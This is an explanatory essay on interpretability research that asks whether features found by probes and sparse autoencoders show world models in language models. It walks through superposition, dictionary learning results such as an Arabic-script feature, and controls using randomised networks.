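# Monosemantic Features and Truth Directions as Evidence of World Models in Neural Networks

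## What would show that a network represents more than surface statistics?

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous quantity of text until the predictions are good. A trained model completes "The capital of France is" correctly, although nobody entered that fact by hand. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network between the text and the prediction. They use dictionary learning to split the network's internal activity into features that each respond to one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also train small classifiers, called probes, on this activity and find directions that separate true statements from false ones.

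Either result might have a simpler explanation than a model of the world. A network that had learned only the statistical regularities of text, such as which words occur together and which phrases tend to follow others, might also show orderly internal patterns, because those regularities reflect how the world is. Telling the two explanations apart is difficult and starts with finding where the patterns occur.

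### From text to activations

The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector they started from, and this running total is called the residual stream. The word "bank" starts with the same vector whether the passage is about rivers or loans, but after a few layers the vectors differ because attention has added information from the preceding words. After the last layer, the network computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector at the final position.

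An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a layer produces for a given input. It is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space can be written as a vector of length 1. The dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, measures how far the activation extends along the direction. In an example with two dimensions instead of thousands, the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1. The activation (3, 1) scores 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along d, and the activation (−1, 2) scores −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0. If sentences about cities regularly score above 2 along d and other sentences score below 2, anyone who has d can tell from an activation whether the sentence is about a city.

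A linear probe uses a learned direction to predict a label from a network's activations. The researcher records the activations for texts with known labels, then fits the direction and cut-off that best reproduce those labels, without changing the network. For several possible answers, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) writes the probe as Wh + b, where h is the activation, each row of the matrix W is a direction for one answer, and b shifts the scores. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) explains that the probe has to be this simple because a deep network in its place could learn to work out the answer itself, and its success would then be no evidence about the language model. Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool of dictionary learning, look for directions without labels.

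Researchers can also change the activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction. For example, adding 2d to (3, 1) gives (4.2, 2.6), which raises the score along d from 2.6 to 4.6. Ablation removes a feature. Subtracting 2.6d from (3, 1) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which scores zero along d and keeps the part perpendicular to d. After either change, the remaining layers run as usual, and researchers check the effect on the output.

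### Form, meaning and prediction

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define form as the observable marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagine an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers, learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help because it has never connected words with the objects they refer to. In their view, more text would not help, because text does not contain those connections.

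A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to large models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the text a language model generates is not grounded in "any model of the world", and that the system stitches together forms from its training data according to how they combine, while readers supply the coherence. An experiment cited by Bender and Koller supports this suspicion. BERT, a language model from 2018, did remarkably well on a test of argument comprehension by exploiting cue words, but its score fell to chance when researchers added versions of the examples with one piece negated.

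The opposing view is that predicting text well may require modeling the situation it describes. That situation changes by rules that are not rules of language. For example, if Janet gives Jack a top, she no longer has it, even if the story leaves this out. Andreas argues that a good way to predict the next sentence, and maybe the only fully reliable one, is to infer the situation behind the text so far, work out how it will change, and describe the result. His example offers evidence for both sides. In a children's story, Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny objects that he already has one. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continued the dialogue on topic and gave the next turn to the right speaker, but it had Janet announce that she would get Jack a top. Andreas adds that later models have no trouble with this example.

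Both camps describe text as a projection. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, calls it "a projection of the world" from which a network learns a compressed representation of what lies behind it. Bender and Koller call the islanders' messages a projection of their intentions, and think it hopeless to reconstruct the intentions from the messages alone. So the two camps disagree partly about whether one can recover what lies behind the text, which is at least partly an empirical question.

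Andreas's argument does not settle whether a network models the situation a text describes. It shows that doing so would help, but training may still find a simpler method that works nearly as well. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave almost perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When researchers blocked a random 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent internal street map.

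Such experiments cannot test all of the sceptical position. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that meaning belongs to the practice of giving and assessing reasons, and that even a rich representation derives from that practice, so enriching it brings a system no closer to meaning. If that is right, no finding about activations could show that a network means anything. But the claim that a network contains no model of the world is separate, and one would look for evidence against it in the activations. One can do so before settling the philosophical question of whether such a model would amount to belief or understanding.

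### How much "world model" claims

People use "world model" in senses of very different strength. In the weakest sense, a network has a world model if its activations encode some facts about the world, such as that a text concerns Paris or that a reviewer was pleased. A stronger sense also requires relations among the facts, such as that Paris is in France as Tokyo is in Japan, and that Paris is closer to Lyon than to Tokyo. In the strongest sense, the network also updates what it encodes consistently as the text goes on, and uses the result in its predictions. Andreas compares a printed map of the solar system, which answers many questions about sizes and distances, with an orrery, a clockwork model whose crank moves the planets forward in time, so that it can also answer questions about the next eclipse. Evidence that a network encodes facts as a map does is not evidence that it can update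 them as an orrery does. Vafa, Chen and colleagues test for a world model at the strongest end in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They treat the world as a machine with definite states and fixed rules for moving between them, and measure whether a network has recovered that machine.

The most careful definition at the weaker end comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into data (someone writes a text about it), and f₁ the part of the network up to some layer, which turns the data into an activation. Let g be a simple read-out from the activation, such as a linear probe, and φ a simple description of the world, such as the label a person would give. The network contains a world model if

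φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for the states in question, at least to a good approximation. In words: describing the situation directly gives the same result as writing it up, running the text through the network and reading the activation. Both φ and g have to be simple, because with an arbitrary g one could read almost anything into almost any network.

Their standard example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. Here w includes the reviewer's state of mind, φ is a human judgement of sentiment, and g picks out the value of that neuron. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are weak, since they cover the current state of the world but not the effects of actions. The criteria do exclude a program that predicts every next position in noughts and crosses correctly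 by looking up move sequences in a table. Nobody would want to say that such a program had a model of the game, so accuracy alone can neither establish that a network has a world model nor rule it out.

### Five tests, and a feature for Paris

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations along which passages about Paris score high. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the direction does on five tests. Most follow conditions that Li and colleagues set out, and the test about wording checks for the kind of failure that BERT showed.

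The first test is decodability. A simple probe along the direction should distinguish passages about Paris from passages about other places, when tested on passages that were not used to find the direction. If it fails, the property is not there in this form. Success is limited evidence, and the probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. In one of Andreas's experiments, on instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, a probe recovered the state of a beaker about 75% of the time, while assuming that no beaker ever changes gave the right answer 63% of the time.

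A direction that only detects the string "Paris" would pass a test that always uses that word, so the wording has to vary. The score should stay high for "the French capital", "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" and a Japanese passage about Paris, but low for Paris Hilton, Paris of Troy and Paris, Texas. Invariance to wording rules out a detector for particular words. It is harder to rule out a detector for vocabulary associated with Paris, because passages about the city tend to mention the Seine and the Louvre whatever they call it. A careful test set therefore includes a passage that uses this vocabulary to describe a French café in Osaka.

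The probe might also succeed because of the data rather than the training. A network with random weights still gives different words different vectors, and with thousands of dimensions, a probe can often find a direction that fits the labels. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the network tests for this. If it sorts the passages equally well, training contributed nothing. Li and colleagues add a stricter condition, that no equally simple function should be able to read the property directly from the input. This matters because tables of which words occur near which already contain a rough linear model of gender and of countries and their capitals, without any neural network. Input can also contain information about a whole dynamical system. Takens proved that, given a long enough series of readings of one quantity in a system with n dimensions, windows of 2n + 1 successive readings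 are generally enough to reconstruct the dynamics of the whole system. A network given such a series would seem to have discovered the system, even though the input already contained that information. The comparison for the Paris feature should therefore include a probe on simple word statistics as well as one on an untrained network.

A similar problem arises at the output. If the text stops just before the word "Paris", a direction in the last layers may encode only that the next word is "Paris". Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" only if it could not be read just as simply from the output.

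The evidence so far doesn't show that the network uses the direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature conflates two claims, that a property becomes readable in the activations and that later layers use it. Probes support only the first claim. Testing the second requires an intervention. For example, when Radford's team fixed the sentiment neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. A later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, though Li and colleagues find its results unclear. For Paris, one could ablate the direction and test whether the model can still name the river that runs past the Eiffel Tower, or add the direction while the model continues a passage about an unnamed city. If this only makes the word "Paris" more frequent, the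 direction may affect only vocabulary. It would be stronger evidence if the inhabitants began to speak French and the river became the Seine. A random direction of the same length should have neither effect. A negative result is harder to interpret, because many layers read from and write to the residual stream, and an effective change may have to happen at several of them at once.

The last test is structural correspondence, which requires more than one feature. Li and colleagues think of a world model as a homomorphic image of whatever produces the data, meaning a simplified copy that preserves relations. In such a model, the step from the representation of Paris to that of France should resemble the step from Tokyo to Japan, and the representations of cities might be arranged to match their positions on the globe. Passing this test would rule out a collection of accurate but unconnected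 labels. The earlier controls still apply because, as Andreas points out, one can also extract map-like arrangements from methods that only count words and are much older than neural language models.

Passing all five tests would show a good deal about how a network represents Paris, but it would leave open whether the network has a world model in the strongest sense, because none of the tests checks whether it updates a traveller's location when the train leaves for Lyon. The answer may also be mixed. Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks combine a partial world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb, and Andreas, after reviewing his own positive results, thinks a mixture of surface patterns and deeper modelling is probable.

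### Are concepts directions?

The Paris example relied on the assumption that a property corresponds to a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey, Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers using the term by December 2025 and found that people mean different things by it. They adopt Smith's (2024) distinction between a weak form, in which some of the features that networks use are directions, and a strong form, in which all of them are.

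The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode every feature as a direction, looks false. Engels and colleagues found that two transformer models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in a circle. This makes sense because a straight line would put the first and last days farthest apart, even though one follows the other. Csordás and colleagues found that a recurrent network, an older design, encoded a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion.

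Relations cause a different kind of trouble. One way to write the hypothesis, which Zhang and McCoy use, is that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If a network represented a sequence only by adding up one vector per item, 2, 1, 7 would get the same activation as 2, 7, 1, and "the actor will see the chef" the same as "the chef will see the actor". Giving each combination of word and position its own vector would fix this, but natural language would require far too many vectors. Zhang and McCoy propose that networks bind each item to its role by multiplying the two vectors into a grid of products, and then add up the grids. An approximation built this way accounted for over 60% of the variance in the activations of three large language models on simple subject–verb–object sentences. That fit is respectable but far from complete, and the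 sentences all followed one template. Still, it suggests that a list of active features alone won't show who did what to whom.

The weak form has the opposite defect, that almost nothing could refute it. Show that some feature is not a direction, and a defender can reply that it was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues would therefore drop the general claim and state the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of test inputs at a time. A feature with correct value y(x) for input x is linearly represented there if some W and b keep the average error of the probe within a stated tolerance ε:

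E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

where ℓ measures the error on one input. Whether the network uses the representation is then a separate claim, which needs its own intervention.

Results shift with each of these choices. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly solved 75% of analogies of the type "man is to woman as king is to what" on one test and under 30% on a larger one. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues found that linear relations tend to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, and not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. This gives sceptics some support, because it ties the clearest internal structure to how often words occur together. It also makes famous capitals the easiest test case, though it doesn't make the structure any less real.

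Linear probes and sparse autoencoders need only the weak form, and only for the property under study. If a linear probe fails, the property does not lie along a direction at that layer, but the network may still encode it in some other way.

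## How does dictionary learning find monosemantic features?

Dictionary learning uses only a network's activations, so unlike a probe, it isn't limited to properties that someone has thought to label. It searches for a collection of directions such that any activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then read the texts on which each direction is active and try to work out what activates it.

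### Why neurons are hard to read

Examining individual neurons would be simpler than dictionary learning, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Each neuron in the feed-forward part of a layer produces one number of the activation, and it fires when that number is above zero. Some neurons have a clear meaning, such as the sentiment neuron in the network trained on Amazon reviews. But one neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page). A researcher who knows only that this neuron fired can infer very little about the text.

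The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations have to overlap, so each neuron is part of many of them.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. Suppose two neurons encode two features, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) therefore defines superposition by the features' directions, counting features as superposed if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

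Bricken's team, at the AI company Anthropic, found another way polysemantic neurons arise. They had tried to prevent superposition by training models with very sparse activations, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. A single active neuron cannot form overlapping combinations with others, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The team explains this with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or does not. Each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token.

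If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly whenever A occurs, so the loss is zero. In the other three quarters of cases, it can only assign equal probability to three tokens, which gives a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model can always narrow the next token down to two, so the loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's design would not make its neurons monosemantic, and that researchers have to look for monosemantic features after training.

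### More features than dimensions

A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Whether a network can use the extra ones depends on how often the features occur together. An example from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, shows why. They place three colours in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

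red = (1, 0), green = (−½, √3/2), blue = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. We can read the colours from a point by taking its dot product with each direction and replacing negative results with zero. This replacement is a standard neural network operation called ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

With only red active, at strength 1, the point is (1, 0). Its scores along red, green and blue are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which match the original strengths. With red and green both active at strength 1, the point is the sum of their directions, (½, √3/2). Its scores are ½, ½ and −1, which become ½, ½ and 0. The read-out has the right two colours active, but at half their original strength, because each colour subtracts ½ from the other's score. With all three active at strength 1, the directions sum to zero, so the read-out is zero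 for every colour.

Such errors are rare if each feature is rarely active. Suppose each colour is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then 99% of the inputs with any active colour have exactly one, and the read-out is correct for these. If each colour is active half the time, the figure falls to 43%. Most properties of text are rare. For example, few passages are about Paris, and hardly any of those also contain a DNA sequence.

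With more directions, some overlaps become positive. Five directions in a plane, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon, give neighbouring features a dot product of about 0.31, so an active feature also produces weak scores for its two neighbours. Subtracting 0.31 from every score before applying ReLU reduces the neighbours' scores to zero, but it also reduces the active feature's score from 1 to 0.69. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored more extra features as the features became rarer, and arranged them in pentagons and tetrahedra. They thought this geometry was probably partly specific to the toy setting.

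How many features could a layer hold in this way? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove limits for the case where at most k out of m features are active at once. If any two directions overlap by less than μ, then the k active features together disturb any single reading by less than kμ. To keep the error below ε, it is enough for the overlaps to be below ε/k. Randomly chosen directions satisfy this once the number of dimensions d reaches roughly

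d ≈ k² log m / ε²

up to a constant factor. Squaring the number of features only doubles the dimensions needed, but doubling the number active at once quadruples them. Garg and colleagues also prove that no linear read-out can do much better, and that adding a bias and a ReLU hardly helps. A more elaborate decoder could manage with a number of dimensions that grows only in proportion to k. These are worst cases. If the active features are a random selection, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a simple read-out can usually still identify which ones are active when there are many more of them.

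This mathematics shows that a network can use superposition with little interference between features. To find out whether a trained language model does, one has to look for the directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

Finding the directions is harder than reading colours from the plane, because neither the directions nor the strengths are known in advance. Bricken and colleagues assume that each activation x is approximately a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of directions:

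x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1, fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant offset. The strengths come from an encoder, which resembles the read-out in the colour example:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Each row of the matrix Wₑ is a direction used for detecting one feature, and bₑ shifts the scores, usually to suppress interference. A decoder then multiplies each strength by its dᵢ and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. Encoder and decoder together form the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Training adjusts both of them to reduce

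L = average of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) )

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all active features, and the number λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

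The colour plane also shows why the penalty is needed. A dark red with strengths (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, ⅔, ⅔) land on the same point, and both reconstruct it with zero squared error. The penalty is ⅓λ for the dark red and 7/3 λ for the salmon, so training favours the dark red, which has only one active feature. If the original was salmon, the autoencoder gets it wrong. The method therefore depends on the assumption that sparse explanations are usually the true ones.

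The direction that detects a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" and a "happy" feature whose representing directions overlap. A detector for "cat" works perfectly if it is at right angles to the direction for "happy" and less than 90 degrees from the direction for "cat". Similarly, Bricken and colleagues found in practice that features with closely related meanings had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions tilted away from one another, which reduced confusion between them.

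Bricken's team deliberately chose a sparse autoencoder over more powerful dictionary learning algorithms. One reason was scale. The other, which matters more for the question of what a network represents, was that a more powerful algorithm might recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot use. Such information could hardly be part of the network's model of anything. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same design as a feed-forward layer, so a layer of the network could probably use whatever information the autoencoder recovers.

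During training, the autoencoder gets no information about how the activations affect the next token, so if a feature has a sensible effect on the output, the researchers did not build that effect in.

### A feature for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer, small enough to study closely. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. Its feed-forward part has 512 neurons. They then trained autoencoders of different sizes on 8 billion activations of those neurons and focused mostly on one with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons.

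One of these features responds to Arabic script. To check this without relying on their own impression, the researchers built a proxy, a formula that estimates from a text's characters how much more probable the text would be in Arabic script than in the Pile at large. Arabic-script tokens make up only 0.13% of the data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, a more than 600-fold increase. This share rises with the feature's activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5.

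The feature also does not fire on some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-" (the definite article), where a different Arabic feature fires instead. Across 40 million tokens, the first feature's activity has a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The researchers then ablated the feature, which made the model worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script. The only predictions that improved were for punctuation that other scripts also use. They also pinned the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the model generated Arabic script instead of more numbers.

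No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script as the feature does. Only one neuron has any Arabic script among the 20 texts that activate it most strongly, and it appears in just one of them. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Such a mixture makes sense under superposition, because a text is rarely in two of these languages at once. Someone who studied only the neurons would probably have missed that the model distinguishes Arabic.

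The Arabic feature does well on the decodability and causal use tests applied to the Paris direction. But it also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script, so it tracks the characters rather than the language or the subject of the text. In Bender and Koller's terms, it is a feature of form. The team selected it, along with features for Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits), because these properties are easy to define by their characters. This made the checks rigorous, but it also means that the most carefully verified features in the study are among the least informative about a world model.

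### The rest of the dictionary

Hand-picked examples might be exceptional, so Bricken and colleagues also rated a random sample. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He tried to interpret each one, then rated how confident he was in the interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the texts and the effects on the output, across the whole range of activity and not only at its peak. The median score was 12 out of 14 for the features and 0 for the neurons, which means he could not form a hypothesis for the typical neuron.

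The team also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation of each feature and use it to predict which tokens the feature would make more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The human ratings came from a single member of the team, so they are weak evidence alone, but the automatic test supports them.

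Some features concern more than characters. Bricken and colleagues mention features for Australia, Canada, Africa, and Israel and Palestine, which raise the probability of place names from those regions where the grammar calls for a place name. These features are closer to a world model in the weakest sense. But a table of which place names appear in similar texts might give much the same result, and the study does not compare the features with such a table.

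Many other features combine a token with its context. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different kinds of text. The one for mathematical prose raises the probability of "denominator" and "theorem". Such a feature both describes the text so far and helps choose the next word. These roles are hard to separate in this model because it has only one layer, so its features act almost directly on the output. A feature that encodes little besides what comes next would fail Li and colleagues' condition that a world model should not be just as easy to read from the output.

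To measure how much of the layer the features account for, the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The predictions became worse, but only by 21% as much as when the whole layer was set to zero. In this sense the features recover 79% of the layer's contribution, and a dictionary with 131,072 features recovers 94.5%. These percentages make the reconstruction look better than it is, because setting a layer to zero is so destructive that almost any replacement does well by comparison. The team also reports reaching similar figures by training a transformer with a much smaller feed-forward layer.

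Finally, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, and trained another autoencoder on its activations. They matched each feature of the first model with the feature of the second whose activity correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The Arabic feature's match had a correlation of 0.91. The features are therefore not accidents of one training run. However, both models had the same design and training text, so the features might recur because they reflect regularities in the text. The team also ran the method on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, to check whether the features belong to the network at all.

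### One feature or three

The researcher chooses how many features a dictionary has, and this choice affects what it contains. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. They call this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one fires mainly on letters and another on digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so after a token with a single digit, the next token is unlikely to begin with a digit. The third feature's role was unclear until the researchers decoded the strings it responds to and found that, unlike the strings behind the other two, they contained ordinary readable text. A probe would not have found this feature, because nobody would have thought to label base64 strings by whether they hide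 readable text.

Similarly, the feature for "the" in mathematical prose splits into features for "the" in machine learning, abstract algebra and the theory of gravitation, each of which raises the predicted probability of nouns from its own subject. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the network has an ideal set of fine-grained features, arranged in clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. On this view, splitting is harmless because a larger dictionary only describes the clusters in more detail. But features can also merge as the dictionary grows, and Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy fell smoothly as they increased sparsity. If there were one correct set of features, accuracy might have dropped suddenly once the autoencoder could no longer use all of them. They take the smooth decline as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

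Feature absorption is a related fault that is harder to explain as a difference of scale. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a broad feature failing to fire on part of what it should cover. Suppose one feature responds to words that begin with S and another to the word "snake". On the word "snake", activating both features incurs a larger L1 penalty than activating only a snake feature whose direction includes a little of the S direction. Training can therefore produce an S feature that fires on every S word except "snake". *Tree SAE* (2026) measures absorption with a test from Chanin and colleagues, which selects the features that best indicate a word's first letter and then counts the words on which they fail.

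*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to the sparsity objective, which treats every input separately and so doesn't reward the autoencoder for using the same feature whenever the same property occurs. If this diagnosis is right, a gap in a feature, such as the S feature's exception for snakes in the example, may come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

### Networks with more layers

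Features in the one-layer model act almost linearly on the output, so one would expect to find linear features there. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this might not carry over to deeper models. Cunningham and colleagues, working in parallel, applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small language models with several layers. They mostly studied the residual stream, and used the same directions to detect features and to represent them.

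"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" scored features automatically. GPT-4 read texts on which a feature was active and wrote a description, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the features scored far higher than random directions and directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). By layer 4 they no longer scored higher than ICA directions, and in the last layer they improved little on any alternative. Scores were uneven even in an early layer. The first five features listed for layer 1 include one for words with W (0.55), one for legal terms (0.19), and one whose description did not predict its activity (−0.11).

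The decline in later layers may come from a limit of the scoring method. Features there are often easier to understand from their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see. For example, a last-layer feature that fires inside parentheses mostly raises the probability of a closing parenthesis. The decline still matters, because one might hope to find more abstract content in the later layers.

Their causal experiment used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". The researchers ran a second version with Vanessa in place of Bob, recorded its features, and copied them one at a time into the run on the first sentence. They then measured how close the predictions came to those for the second version. Copying a fairly small number of features had as much effect as copying many more PCA directions, and an autoencoder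 trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. So sparse features isolate what the model uses for this task more precisely than the alternatives do. Because the experiment changes only the name, it does not test whether the model represents Bob as the person who now has the snack.

The reconstructions also lost a good deal of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly the difference between choosing the next token from 25 equally likely options and choosing it from 40. In the feed-forward layers, many features were dead, meaning they never became active on any text. Bricken's team had the same problem on a smaller scale. They repeatedly reset inactive features during training, and 168 of 4,096 were still dead.

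Both studies date from 2023, and the method has changed since. Some early changes addressed a bias in the loss that makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If a single feature is active with true strength a, and f is the autoencoder's estimate, then minimising the loss (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2, which is too low. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes several remedies. Gated SAEs detect which features are active separately from estimating their strengths, and apply the penalty only to the detection. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths for each input. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and other groups have trained them on open models such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

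Researchers have also begun to decompose more than activations. Shi and colleagues describe transcoders, which use sparse features to approximate a layer's output from its input, and methods that split the trained weights into components. These methods come closer to explaining how a network uses a feature, whereas the original autoencoder shows only that the feature is present.

Bricken and colleagues became more confident that some version of superposition is real, but less sure of the simple picture of separate, evenly spaced directions. Related features cluster together, and some may not be single directions at all. If a network encodes a property along a curve or surface, a dictionary could keep splitting it into more features indefinitely, and the network might have no definite number of features. They asked whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether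 features are a convenient description after the fact. Features recurred in a second model, which suggested to them that features have some existence beyond a single network, but they remained agnostic on the question.

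## Do the features belong to the network or to the method?

An autoencoder that searches for sparse patterns may find some in any sufficiently regular data, and text is full of regularities. Tidy features might therefore reflect the text or the method rather than anything the network learned. Researchers keep this question open by calling each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary a "latent", whether or not it matches a feature of the network.

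One can make three claims about a dictionary. The weakest is that some latents are real, meaning that they match something the trained network encodes and uses. A stronger claim is that the dictionary is unique, so that a second attempt would produce the same one. The third is that it is complete, so that it includes everything the network encodes. Evidence for a world model requires only that some latents are real. Completeness matters when someone argues that the network does not represent something because the dictionary lacks it.

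### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Most of the autoencoder's latents responded to only one token each, as one would expect if the model still gave each token its own vector but computed nothing meaningful from it.

"Towards Monosemanticity" also argues from the features' downstream effects, which requires no comparison with a scrambled model. The autoencoder is not trained on those effects, so when they make sense, as the Arabic feature's do, they must come from the network. This is a good argument, but it covers only latents whose effects someone has measured, and researchers usually judge large dictionaries by automated interpretability scores instead.

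Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested automated interpretability scores on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each model and of randomised copies. In one copy, they replaced each weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token vectors. A third was the model before training. They also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that two occurrences of "cat" had unrelated vectors.

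Heap and colleagues had a language model describe each latent they sampled, as in Cunningham's study, and then use the description to judge whether the latent fires on tokens marked in other texts. They scored its judgments by AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the randomised copies overlapped. Only the version with fresh random vectors fell to near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised copies scored lower than the trained network, as in Bricken's study, but the gap was narrower in larger models.

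A little algebra shows how a random network could produce such results. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z lists their strengths, nearly all of them zero. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few strengths are active. An autoencoder can find the new directions even though the network hasn't been trained. Real layers also contain ReLUs and other operations that this equation leaves out. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve sparse structure and may sharpen it, but they don't claim to know which effect explains the transformer results.

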